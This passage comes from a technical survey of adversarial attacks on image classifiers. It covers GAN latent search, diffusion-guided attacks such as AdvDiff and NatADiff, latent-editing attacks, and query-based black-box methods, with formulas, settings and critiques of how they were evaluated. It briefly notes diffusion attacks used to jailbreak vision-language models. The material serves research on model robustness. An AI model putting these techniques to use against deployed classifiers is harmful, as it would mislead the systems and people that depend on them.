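1. Choose a source class, which people should see, and a target label, which the victim f should return. Draw a random latent z⁰.
2. Generate g(z, source), starting from z = z⁰, and compute the loss L = L_0 + λ_1·L_1 + λ_2·L_2, where

L_0 = −log f(target | g(z, source))

L_1 = the average over i of max(0, |z_i − z⁰_i| − ε)

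L_2 = −log c(source | g(z, source))

3. Adjust z by gradient descent for 100 to 500 steps.
4. If the victim returns the target label, keep the image. Otherwise, draw a new z⁰ and start again.

L_0 falls as the victim becomes more confident in the wrong label. L_1 is zero until a latent value has moved by more than ε. It mainly keeps the images varied, because without it the searches for a class might all end at the same picture. L_2 penalises images that the auxiliary classifier no longer assigns to the source class. If the classifier's probability for that class falls from 0.9 to 0.1, L_2 rises from about 0.1 to 2.3. However, Song and colleagues set λ_2 to zero in all their MNIST attacks, so L_2 affected only the attacks on the other two datasets.

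A second version adds a little noise, ε_attack · tanh(τ), to the generated image and adjusts τ together with z. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise cannot change any pixel value by more than ε_attack.

Five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image, choosing "N/A" if it did not look legitimate, and the majority vote determined the label. The attack succeeded if this label matched the source class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the votes matched the known labels 99.6% of the time.

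The table gives success rates in percent against three adversarially trained networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the CelebA network labels faces as male or female. The noise budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 (about 8/255) on SVHN and CelebA.

| Data | PGD | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Mądry and colleagues' network) | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
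| SVHN | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The PGD column shows how robust each network was, and the SVHN network was evidently not very robust. This column cannot be compared fairly with the others. PGD's rate is the share of test images on which it fooled the network. The latent search restarts until it fools the network, and the workers saw only images that had done so. Its rate is the share of those images that the workers accepted, so failed searches do not affect it.

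Most of the MNIST errors were specific to the network under attack. Song and colleagues tested three other networks, none of them certified, on the images that were made without noise and that people had accepted. These networks labelled 92.7% to 95.1% of the images correctly.

### Why a certificate around known images does not help

Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST networks with certified defences. A certificate proves that no change to a given labelled image within a stated norm ball can cause an error. With an l_infinity budget of 0.1, the certificates guaranteed that no attack could succeed on more than 35.0% of MNIST images for the first network and 5.8% for the second. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit that fooled each network, and people accepted 86.6% of the images for the first network and 88.8% for the second.

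These results do not contradict the proofs, because each certificate covers only a small region around one known digit. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, so moving a stroke by two pixels changes some pixel values by nearly 1, about ten times the certified distance. A newly generated 7 will therefore usually lie outside the certified region around every known 7. A defender could compute a certificate around the generated image, but if the network mislabels that image, the proof can at most show that nearby images get the same wrong label.

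Nor is 88.8% an error rate on new digits, because it again counts only images that had already fooled the network.

PGD can reach similar success rates against both networks with budgets of 0.31 and 0.2, but the changes become more obvious. When people were shown an adversarial digit and a real one, they picked out the adversarial digit about 90% of the time if it came from PGD and about 77% of the time if it was generated from scratch, compared with 50% for guessing.

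### AdvDiff: guiding a diffusion model towards an error

AC-GAN works poorly on ImageNet, and better GANs still have a more basic problem. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) argue in *AdvDiff* that following the attacked classifier's gradient moves the latent vector z away from the random values the generator was trained on. This vector also has few dimensions, so a small change to it can alter the whole content of the image. Their attack instead uses a diffusion model and spreads the adversarial change over many steps.

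At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the class label y and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, y) − w · ε(x_t)

The weight w controls how strongly the image follows the label. After using ε̃ for an ordinary denoising step, AdvDiff moves the result slightly towards a wrong label y_a:

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + s · σ_t² · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x_{t−1})

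Here p_f is the victim's probability, s sets the strength of the guidance, and σ_t² is the variance of the random noise in that step.

The factor σ_t² comes from Bayes' theorem. An ordinary step draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ_t². To favour images that the victim labels y_a, multiply the density by p_f(y_a | x). If log p_f is roughly linear near m, with gradient G, the exponent of the product is, up to a constant,

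−‖x − m‖² / (2σ_t²) + G · (x − m)

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and mean m + σ_t²·G. With s = 1, AdvDiff shifts the mean by exactly σ_t²·G. The adversarial change is therefore small at steps where the diffusion model's variance is small.

Unlike AdvAD, AdvDiff gives the victim the noisy image itself instead of an estimate of the final one, so the guidance has little effect early in the process. AdvDiff partly makes up for this by running the whole process several times. After each run it computes the victim's gradient on the finished image x_0 and adds it to the starting noise:

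x_T ← x_T + a · σ̄_T² · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x_0)

The weight *a* sets the strength of this correction, and σ̄_T² is the noise variance at level T. Dai and colleagues used up to five runs on ImageNet and ten on MNIST. Their ImageNet model uses deterministic DDIM steps, so in that model the gradient changes the predicted noise instead.

An untargeted version lowers the victim classifier's probability for the true class instead of raising it for a chosen wrong class. The table gives success rates in percent on two ImageNet ResNet-50s. AutoAttack perturbed clean images made by the same diffusion model, with a budget of 8/255. BigGAN is a GAN that can generate images of ImageNet classes.

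| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1 | 56.2 |
| Latent search with BigGAN | 96.8 | 81.5 |
| AdvDiff | 99.8 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5 | 94.5 |

On MNIST, AdvDiff fooled a small PGD-trained network, LeNet5, 88.6% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the latent search and 25.6% for PGD.

These comparisons lack a baseline error rate on images the diffusion model generates without guidance. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so the PGD-trained ResNet-50 would probably misclassify a fair number of unguided images too. Part of the 92.4% may therefore be ordinary error.

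### NatADiff: steering towards two classes at once

Classifiers also misclassify some unaltered photographs, often because the background or a nearby object usually appears with another class. A network that relies on the sea to recognise sharks may fail on a shark lying on sand. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) try to generate images that cause this kind of error by mixing in features of a second class.

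They use Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. At each step it predicts the noise without any text, with the name of the true class ("tiger"), and with both names ("toilet paper and tiger"). Let v_true and v_both be the differences that the two texts make to the prediction. NatADiff combines them as

ε̂ = ε(x_t) + ω·(1 − μ)·v_true + ρ·μ·v_both

With μ = 0, this is ordinary guidance towards a tiger. A larger μ steers the image towards pictures that fit both names. In the main tests, ω and ρ are 7.5 and μ is 0.2, so v_true has weight 6 and v_both has weight 1.5.

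Like AdvDiff, NatADiff uses a classifier's gradient, but it computes the gradient from the classifier's average score on several transformed copies of the estimated final image. Fine adversarial noise that works on one copy tends to fail on others, so the gradient favours visible features. During part of the process, NatADiff also adds noise back and repeats steps so that the diffusion model can repair damage. If the finished image does not fool the surrogate, NatADiff tries again with stronger guidance, up to five attempts in all.

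The wrong class is either random or the one whose name is most similar to the true class according to CLIP, a model that relates text to images. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images for each setting. The table shows the percentage of these images that each network misclassified when ResNet-50 was the surrogate. ViT-H is a large vision transformer.

| Images | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet | Adversarially trained Inception | ViT-H |
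|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| AdvDiff's guidance, similar class | 99.9 | 38.7 | 41.1 | 29.7 |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 36.8 |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3 | 65.3 | 66.8 | 45.3 |

Collins and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gave no meaningful protection, but the two adversarially trained networks are probably weak defences, like those in the ASA tests. PGD training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, yet these networks misclassified fewer of them than the standard ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 did.

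Steering towards both classes also raises the success rate less than the method's description suggests. With random wrong classes and a ResNet-50 surrogate, AdvDiff's guidance fooled the nine tested networks 39.0% of the time on average. NatADiff reached 52.1% with μ = 0, and raising μ to 0.2 added only 4.7 points. Most of the gain over AdvDiff seems to come from the transformed copies, the repeated steps and the different guidance settings.

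The evidence that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors applies mainly to its weaker version, which uses random classes. That version had an FID of 77.3 (lower means more similar) against ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers get wrong, compared with 92.4 for AdvDiff's guidance. The version with similar classes, which fooled the most networks, had an FID of 95.9.

### When the generator makes the error

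All these attacks treat the requested class as the true label. If the generator is given the label 1 but produces a 7, a target classifier that outputs "7" is correct, but the attack still counts as a success. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) raises this problem and counts a success only if human judges also see the intended class. An auxiliary classifier cannot replace the human judges because, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, an image can pass it without looking realistic to people.

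Searching for images where the victim disagrees with the intended label makes the labeling problem worse, because the search also selects images the generator drew wrong. Suppose the generator draws the wrong digit for 1% of latents, and the victim misclassifies 1% of the correctly drawn ones. If the search finds both kinds of disagreement equally easily, about half of its apparent successes will be generator errors. If better training halves the victim's errors, that share rises to two-thirds, so doubtful labels matter most when the victim is robust.

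Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to attribute these adversarial examples to the classifier rather than the generator. A generator turns a few numbers into many, and a classifier does the reverse. They prove an upper limit on the average change in the output of a random matrix with bounded, independent entries, and this limit is lower for a matrix with a generator's dimensions than for one with a classifier's. But a high upper limit does not show that the classifier is sensitive, and trained networks are not random matrices.

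Their human votes are much better evidence, and they revealed failures. Against the two certified networks, people accepted only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant to show a 1. But all five workers agreed on only about half the images across the datasets, so many of the accepted ones may have been ambiguous. Better generators can produce images that people accept more often. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which used StyleGAN, the majority of three workers chose the intended class for 99.2% of 4,800 pictures, mostly of scenes.

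Dai and colleagues had 20 people look for wrong digits among 50 MNIST images from each attack. People marked the digit as wrong in 425 of 1,000 judgements for the latent search and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. If the same shares applied to the attacks on the PGD-trained LeNet5, the latent search's success rate would fall from 79.4% to about 46%, and AdvDiff's from 88.6% to about 80%. Song and colleagues' workers rejected about 15% of the images in their main MNIST test. The difference may come from a separately trained GAN, or from telling people to look for wrong digits.

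On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues used FID and precision and recall, which also compare whole sets of images. These measures usually pool all the classes, so a perfect picture of the wrong class can still score well.

AdvDiff's poor transfer is more reassuring, because it suggests that most of its images probably show the intended class. If they often showed the wrong class, networks that AdvDiff did not attack would reject the intended label too. SENet, for example, misclassified only 10.0% of the images made against ResNet-50, and eleven of the twelve networks tested misclassified between 10% and 39%. The same eleven networks misclassified 36% to 61% of the images from the untargeted version, which could mean either that it transfers better or that more of its images don't show the intended class.

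NatADiff's high transfer rates have the same ambiguity. Collins and colleagues also combined AdvDiff's guidance with Stable Diffusion and attacked ViT-H, targeting random wrong classes. The eight other networks each misclassified between 31.9% and 36.0% of the images, compared with 2.9% to 7.6% of ordinary photographs. Rates this uniform suggest that around a third of Stable Diffusion's images get the wrong label whichever network the attack uses, so a third is probably a better baseline for NatADiff than the error rate on photographs. Text prompts may be part of the cause, since a word like "crane" can produce a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. AdvDiff's own ImageNet generator avoids this confusion by taking class labels directly.

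The value of μ also affects whether the images match their labels. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the average success rate from 52.1% to 69.5%, but some of the images then contained both objects, and others contained only the wrong one. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after inspecting images by hand and finding neither problem at that level. But the best value varied between pairs of classes, so a single setting may still produce some images with doubtful labels.

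They also acknowledge that visible defects inflated the success rate of attacks on ViT-H that used randomly chosen wrong classes. Choosing a similar wrong class largely avoids those defects, but the two classes are then often something like two breeds of dog, and a person without expert knowledge can't tell whether the classifier or the generator got the breed wrong.

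## Editing a photograph with a diffusion model

An attacker can have a diffusion model redraw an existing photograph with small changes, rather than generate a new picture from a label as AdvDiff and NatADiff do. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats the redrawing attack as a special kind of image editing.

### The common procedure

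Most of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed latent instead of from pixels. They usually follow four steps:

1. Encode. An encoder network compresses the photograph into a latent z_0. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, z_0 has 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 numbers, one for every 48 pixel values.
2. Invert. The attacker runs the deterministic DDIM process backwards for some steps. This turns z_0 into a partly noisy latent z_t, from which ordinary denoising leads back to almost the same photograph.
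3. Alter. The attacker looks for a change δ to z_t that makes the classifier err on the finished picture.
4. Denoise. The model removes the noise from the altered latent, and a decoder network turns the result into pixels.

As a formula, the attacker wants to

maximise L(θ, x′, y) over δ, where x′ = decode( denoise( z_t + δ ) )

An attacker with access to gradients backpropagates from the classifier through the decoder and every denoising step to the latent. Each number in the latent affects a patch of at least 8 by 8 pixels, so δ can't change single pixels independently, as PGD can. Denoising also removes much of the fine grain, and the changes that remain tend to follow the shapes and textures of the picture.

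The decoder alone accounts for part of this effect. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) perturbs the autoencoder's latent directly, without diffusion and with a soft limit on pixel change, and still produces mostly smooth, low-frequency changes.

### What keeps the picture similar, and what gets lost

The inversion usually stops before the latent becomes pure noise. A diffusion model sets the layout of a picture in the early, noisy steps and adds detail in the later ones, so a slightly noisy latent already determines the layout. Most attacks also limit the size of δ or penalise visible differences.

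Inversion is not exact, however. A denoising step predicts the noise from the noisier of two latents. An attacker running the step backwards does not have that latent yet, so he uses the prediction for the cleaner one. The two predictions are close, but the errors add up over many steps. Several attacks correct for this by adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt for each photograph until denoising reproduces it well. The autoencoder also loses detail, since it compresses the photograph from 150,528 numbers to 3,136.

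Figures in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) indicate how large these losses are. The paper's weakest attack changes one latent number at a time. With 360 queries per image, it reduced the victim classifiers' accuracy only from 89.4% on the original photographs to 79.6%, yet its pictures had an average SSIM of just 0.721. The strongest attack, which changes all the latent numbers at once, had an SSIM of 0.684. Most of the lost similarity therefore probably comes from redrawing the photograph rather than from the adversarial change.

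The pixel differences are also large. The weak attack's pictures had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, of 24.5 decibels, which means a typical error of about 15 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For a 224-by-224 photograph, that is an l_2 distance of about 23, nearly twice the largest distance possible in an 8/255 ball. Attacks of this kind usually move the image outside the norm ball before they make any adversarial change.

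### Diff-PGD and AdvDiffuser: adversarial steps and denoising in turn

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, keep ordinary PGD on pixels but put a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. Their attack, Diff-PGD, repeats two operations:

x̂ = denoise( x′ with random noise up to level K )

x′ ← Π( x′ + η · sign ∇L(θ, x̂, y) )

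The gradient in the second line is with respect to x′, so it passes through the denoising steps. Π keeps x′ inside the l_infinity ball around the photograph. K controls how much the model redraws. Xue and colleagues found that setting K to 10% to 30% of the full noise range worked well, and they used as few as four denoising steps to save memory.

At K = 100 out of 1,000, the common linear schedule gives noise with a standard deviation of about 41 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. A change of 8 levels to a single pixel is too small to stand out from that noise, so the attack has to make changes that the diffusion model will treat as part of the picture.

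Diff-PGD produces an image x′ that obeys the pixel bound and a redrawn image x̂ that looks more natural but has no bound. Xue and colleagues report that their images transfer better than PGD's and survive purification better. Purification is a defence that adds noise to an input and then removes it before classification. The second finding is not very surprising, because Diff-PGD optimises x′ to fool the classifier after this same treatment.

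Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, also alternate denoising with PGD, but they start from pure noise and use a diffusion model that works on pixels. Each step has three parts:

1. The model removes some noise, given the correct class label.
2. PGD changes the result to fool the classifier. Its l_2 budget is a fraction of the noise scale at that step, so the changes get smaller as the picture becomes clearer.
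3. The attack mixes the result with a copy of the original photograph that has the same amount of noise.

The mixture uses a mask m from Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions on which the victim bases its score for the correct class:

x_{t−1} = m · x_original + (1 − m) · x_attacked

Where m is 1, the photograph is unchanged, so the main object changes little and the attack mostly changes the background. PGD stops as soon as the classifier errs. A classifier will probably mislabel a picture that is mostly noise even without PGD, so PGD can add little until the later steps.

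AdvDiffuser and GA-PGD, a version of the attack that won the 2021 ImageNet contest, both reduced an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy to 0.0% in a white-box test. AdvDiffuser's images were closer to the originals, with an SSIM of 0.99 and an LPIPS of 0.03, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 for GA-PGD. An SSIM of 0.99 is surprising for an attack that starts from noise, but repeated blending with the original may explain it. ImageNet runs take 400 steps, and if each step replaces just 1% of a region with the original, only 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%, of an initial difference remains. But where the mask is exactly zero, nothing in the published algorithm ties the picture directly to the photograph, so either such regions must have been small or the experiments differed from the description.

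### DiffAttack: changing the latent under attention constraints

DiffAttack, by Jianqi Chen and colleagues, follows the common procedure with Stable Diffusion and is a transfer attack. It minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

a · L_attack + b · L_transfer + c · L_structure

L_attack is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so minimising it makes the correct label less likely. The other two terms use the diffusion model's attention maps. A cross-attention map gives each location in the picture a weight that measures how strongly a word in the prompt affects that location. With the prompt "tiger", the weights are high on the tiger. L_transfer is the variance of these weights. The variance is 0.0675 for four locations with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and zero if all four weights are 0.25. Minimising the variance weakens the link between the word and the object.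 Chen and colleagues regard the diffusion model as a second surrogate, trained on a huge number of images, and expect pictures that fool it to fool other networks too.

A self-attention map records how strongly each location draws on every other, which reflects the image's layout. L_structure is the squared difference between the maps for the altered latent and those for an unaltered copy, so it discourages changes to the layout. Altering the text prompt's embedding instead of the latent produced images that transferred poorly.

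In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested DiffAttack images computed on a ResNet-50. The images fooled ten other undefended networks 60.9% of the time on average, compared with 48.7% for PI-FGSM, an attack on pixels. The two attacks had almost the same LPIPS (0.137 and 0.136), so the difference isn't due to larger visible changes, at least as measured by LPIPS. Both rates include photographs that the networks misclassified without an attack, which made up about 11% on average.

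### ACA and SCA: moving among the images a generator can produce

ACA, a 2023 attack, also inverts the photograph and optimises the latent, but it lets the content change more freely. It treats a generator's possible outputs as a manifold, a curved surface of natural-looking images within the much larger space of all pixel combinations. A search that stays on this surface should produce an image that looks like a photograph, though not necessarily like the original.

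In examples from Yuhang Chen and colleagues, ACA added a second aircraft to one picture and redrew the scenery around a van, a tank and a motorcyclist. In the ResNet-50 test by Pan and colleagues, ACA transferred about as well as DiffAttack (60.5%), but its LPIPS was 0.378. Its greater freedom to change the picture therefore made the results much less similar to the originals without making the attack more successful.

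*SCA* (2024) tries to limit this drift. It uses a different inversion method to preserve the photograph's meaning in the latent, then changes the latent under semantic guidance until the attack succeeds.

Similarity scores aren't enough to tell whether a redrawn scene looks natural. When Fazlija and colleagues had people rate images from DiffAttack, ACA and the probabilistic attack described next, none of the three attacks produced images that passed as unmodified.

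### A victim term multiplied by a similarity term

*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) replaces the search for one best image with sampling from a probability distribution. For an original x and a wrong label y′, the density of an adversarial image x′ is

p_adv(x′ | x, y′) ∝ p_vic(x′ | y′) · p_dis(x′ | x)

p_vic(x′ | y′) ∝ exp( −c · L(θ, x′, y′) )

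p_dis(x′ | x) ∝ exp( −D(x, x′) )

The victim term p_vic is high when the classifier confidently gives the wrong label, and the similarity term p_dis is high when the image is close to the original. The density is the product of these terms, so an image needs a reasonable value of both. The constant c sets the terms' relative importance. Suppose image A has a distance of 2 and a loss of 0.1, and image B has a distance of 0.5 and a loss of 3. With c = 1, the exponents are −2.1 and −3.5, so A is about four times as likely as B. With c = 0.1, they are −2.01 and −0.8, so B is more than three times as likely as A.

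Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives c·L + D plus a constant, which is the kind of weighted sum that C&W minimises. If D is the squared l_2 distance, p_dis is a normal distribution centred on the original. D does not need an explicit formula, however. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) explains that any distribution centred on the original implies a distance, so the attacker can use a generative model that produces variations of the photograph. An image of the same object turned slightly may then count as close to the original, even though its pixel values differ greatly.

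With a diffusion model as p_dis, the attack spreads the victim term over the T denoising steps. Each step draws the next image from approximately a normal distribution with

mean = μ + (c/T) · Σ · g

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the ordinary denoising step, and g is the direction that makes the wrong label more likely. The formula has the same form as AdvDiff's guidance, but the diffusion model here reconstructs a particular photograph, and the classifier receives an estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy image itself.

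The researchers also sampled from p_vic alone, with no similarity term, using classifiers of handwritten digits. Samples from an ordinary classifier showed only partial traces of the target digit, while those from an adversarially trained one were meaningful digits. Pushing an image towards the label 3 on a robust model thus tends to make it look like a 3, so it is harder to fool the model while people still see the original digit.

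### APA: learning the photograph before the attack

DiffAttack optimises similarity and success together, but the two aims can require different changes to the latent. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) separates them. Preference alignment trains a generative model towards results that people like. Here, the preferences are those of an attacker who wants the picture to stay similar to the original and to fool models that the attacker can't inspect.

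No training set of such preferences exists, so the attack, APA, computes its own rewards. In the first stage, it fine-tunes the diffusion model on the photograph, with a visual similarity score as the reward. It trains only LoRA parameters, a small set of weights added to the frozen network. In the second stage, gradients from a surrogate classifier guide the denoising towards an image that the surrogate misclassifies, and APA varies the process to make the result less specific to that surrogate.

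APA comes in two versions, SG and GC. In tests by Yuhang Chen and colleagues, APA-GC was the strongest transfer attack, reducing the average accuracy of eleven undefended networks to 17.7%. But it left visible defects, such as a distorted brick wall and scribbles on a racetrack.

### Estimating the change from the victim's probabilities

All the transfer attacks depend on the surrogate making similar errors to the victim. Yuhang Chen and colleagues instead query the victim during denoising. Their attack needs no surrogate and no gradients from the victim, but it does need the probabilities that the victim gives to its labels. They adapted six existing query attacks, of which ZOsignSGD worked best:

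1. Encode the photograph and invert it over the last five of 20 DDIM steps.
2. Decode the current latent and query the victim. The target y′ is the most likely wrong label.
3. Add small random changes to the latent, one at a time, and measure how each affects the log-probability of y′.
4. Combine the measurements into an estimated gradient, and move every latent number by 0.05 in the estimated direction. Repeat until the victim errs or the query budget for this step is used up.
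5. Take one denoising step, guided by the name of the correct class, and return to step 2. After the last denoising step and update, decode the finished picture.

Write S(z) for the log-probability of y′ when the victim receives the decoded latent z. The estimated gradient is

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ_k [ ( S(z + ηu_k) − S(z) ) / η ] · u_k

where each u_k is a list of standard normal random numbers, η is 0.05 and q is 30. If a random change helps, the estimate moves towards it; if it hurts, the estimate moves away. For a latent with just two numbers, suppose S(z) is −3.00. The change u_1 = (1, −0.5) raises it to −2.90 and u_2 = (0.4, 1.2) lowers it to −3.05. The two fractions are 2 and −1, so ĝ is half of 2u_1 − u_2, or (0.8, −1.1). The attack adds 0.05 to the first latent number and subtracts 0.05 from the second.

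Thirty random changes give a poor estimate of a gradient with thousands of components. But the attack uses only the sign of each component, and the update helps on average if the signs are right somewhat more often than wrong.

The attack updates the latent at six points, once before the first denoising step and once after each of the five steps. It makes up to 60 or 120 queries at each point, for a maximum of 360 or 720 per image. Each update has its own cap of 0.1, so changes can accumulate, much as they do over the stages of DASH.

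The table shows results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy and FID are averages over the eleven networks, or over pairs of surrogate and victim for the transfer attacks. Times are for one image with ResNet-50 as the victim or surrogate. S²I-FGSM is a pixel attack designed to transfer.

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) | FID | SSIM | LPIPS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 57.8 | 1 | 0 | – |
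| S²I-FGSM | 41.9 | 77.2 | – | – | 1.2 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4 | 65.4 | 0.664 | 0.143 | 18.3 |
| ACA | 38.6 | 64.8 | 0.565 | 0.386 | 115.3 |
| APA-SG | 28.0 | 65.2 | 0.650 | 0.250 | 87.3 |
| APA-GC | 17.7 | 72.0 | 0.667 | 0.220 | 82.9 |
| Latent ZOsignSGD, 360 queries | 21.3 | 59.4 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 10.3 |
| Latent ZOsignSGD, 720 queries | 12.1 | 59.6 | 0.685 | 0.107 | 12.2 |

With 720 queries, the score-based attack reduced the networks' accuracy to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for APA-GC. If the networks' remaining correct answers were all on photographs they had also classified correctly before the attacks, the score-based attack fooled them on about 86% of the photographs they originally got right, and APA-GC on about 80%. The unaltered photographs already had an FID of 57.8 because the reference set contains other images. The score-based attack raised FID by 1.8 and APA-GC by 14.2.

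ACA shows why FID alone is not enough. It had the lowest FID of the transfer attacks here but by far the worst LPIPS, as expected if it turns photographs into natural pictures of something slightly different. Its FID is also uncertain, since Pan and colleagues measured values between 76.6 and 85.3 on a similar test.

The score-based attack's advantage over APA-GC depends on the number of queries. With 360 queries, it left the victim model more accurate than APA-GC did, even though APA-GC makes no queries to that model. A service that returns only a label, or that blocks a user after a hundred near-identical pictures, would stop the score-based attack in this form. The transfer averages also include poorly matched surrogates, which a well-informed attacker would avoid.

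The score-based attack's advantage over APA-GC also varies across the attacked networks, and nearly half of it comes from the two Mixer networks. The score-based attack left them about 4.5% accurate, while APA-GC left them 17.4% and 19.5% accurate. APA-GC was slightly stronger on the transformer Swin-B, leaving it 21.2% accurate, compared with 22.4% for the score-based attack. Yuhang Chen and colleagues also tested four adversarially trained networks, but they ran no tests with human viewers.

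The other query attacks were more effective when they changed many latent numbers at once. With 720 queries, three more methods of this kind left accuracy between 12.6% and 16.7%. Square Attack, which changes one square patch at a time, left it at 24.1%, and the method that changes a single number left it at 70.8%.

The researchers then used the diffusion model's knowledge of classes to help the attack. At each step, adaptive-target guidance takes the victim's most likely wrong label and steers the denoising towards it as well as towards the correct class:

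ε̃ = ε(z_t) + w · v_true + s · v_wrong

As in NatADiff, each v is the change in predicted noise caused by a class name. With w = 2.5 and s = 1.5, average accuracy fell from 12.1% to 7.9% with only five more queries, while FID rose to 63.0. ResNet-50 was still 85.2% accurate against this guidance alone, so most of the drop in accuracy comes from the query-based changes to the latent.

A second method, target-search guidance, uses extra queries to find a small change to the prompt's embedding. It barely affects FID, but the classifier's accuracy was still 15.4% after 665 queries, so an attacker with ZOsignSGD does better to use those queries on the latent.

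An attacker who sees only the predicted label has a harder task. Yuhang Chen and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump, which starts from a picture of another class and moves along the classifier's decision boundary towards the original. Under this attack, ResNet-50's accuracy was 37.9% with 360 queries and 45.2% with 7,200. More queries made the attack worse because they brought the pictures closer to the boundary, where rounding to 8-bit values often restored the correct label, a weakness AdvAD-X shares.

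### IDATA: undoing the steps to save memory

Computing a gradient through many denoising steps normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which has limited most latent attacks to a few steps. IDATA, by Pan and colleagues, makes each step exactly reversible, so it can recompute earlier results instead of storing them.

IDATA keeps two copies of the latent, z_x and z_y, and uses each to predict the noise for the other:

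u = a · z_x + b · ε(z_y)

v = a · z_y + b · ε(u)

Here a and b are the coefficients of the DDIM step. To reverse the step, IDATA computes z_y = (v − b · ε(u)) / a and then z_x = (u − b · ε(z_y)) / a, so it never has to invert the noise-predicting network ε. For example, let a = 1 and b = −0.1, and let ε square its input. From z_x = 2 and z_y = 3, the step gives u = 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and v = 3 − 0.121 = 2.879. Reversing it gives z_y = 2.879 + 0.121 = 3 and z_x = 1.1 + 0.9 = 2. After each step, IDATA also mixes the two copies slightly and reversibly to stop them from drifting apart.

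The method cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and left the success rate almost unchanged (67.1% before and 67.3% after). It also removes the approximation error of ordinary inversion.

IDATA also restricts the change. It splits the latent with a Haar wavelet, alters only the coarse part, and adds an LPIPS penalty on the finished picture. This is nearly the opposite of SSAH, which hides its changes in fine detail. Pan and colleagues argue that coarse features transfer better because they are more alike across networks, but their ablation doesn't support this. With reversible steps, the restriction lowered LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138 but also reduced success from 67.3% to 65.0%. It seems to keep pictures closer to the originals but make the attack transfer somewhat less well.

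With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, IDATA fooled the other ten networks 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for DiffAttack, and had a slightly lower LPIPS (0.133 against 0.137). With Swin-B and a Mixer as surrogates, it beat the best competing attack by 0.8 and 1.4 points, respectively. The published averages for Inception-v3 include the surrogate itself; without it, IDATA averages 37.6% and ACA 36.7%. These small leads on one set of 1,000 photographs are weak evidence that IDATA transfers better, so its clearest advance is that it uses less memory.

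### Vision-language models

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys 18 papers on diffusion attacks against image classifiers and ten on attacks against vision-language models, which take a picture and text and answer in words. It describes the second group as work on jailbreaks, which succeed when the model gives an answer that its safety training should prevent. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it causes a wrong label, so the two sets of success rates are not directly comparable. Across text, image and vision-language targets, the survey concludes that diffusion attacks are still less effective against closed frontier models, the most capable commercial systems, whose weights are private. The high success rates on ImageNet classifiers are therefore little guide to how these edited photographs would affect such systems.

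## Success rates against adversarially trained models

Many papers on perceptual and unrestricted attacks report that an attack also works on adversarially trained models, but these models vary widely in robustness. Some were trained on single-step gradient attacks, and an attacker with access to their gradients can fool them on nearly every image. Others were trained on PGD, and the best of these still classify about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly under the standard test attack at 4/255. A 95% success rate is therefore roughly what one would expect against an old single-step network, but it would be remarkable against a good PGD-trained one, at least for an attack that keeps to the same pixel bound.

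### Single-step training and misleading gradients

In 2017, running PGD at every training step took a great deal of compute on a dataset as large as ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues instead trained an Inception-v3 on examples from a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, with a budget of up to 16/256. The network withstood single-step attacks but remained vulnerable to multi-step ones.

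Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why. With FGSM as the attack, single-step training minimises

L(θ, x + ε · sign ∇L(θ, x, y), y)

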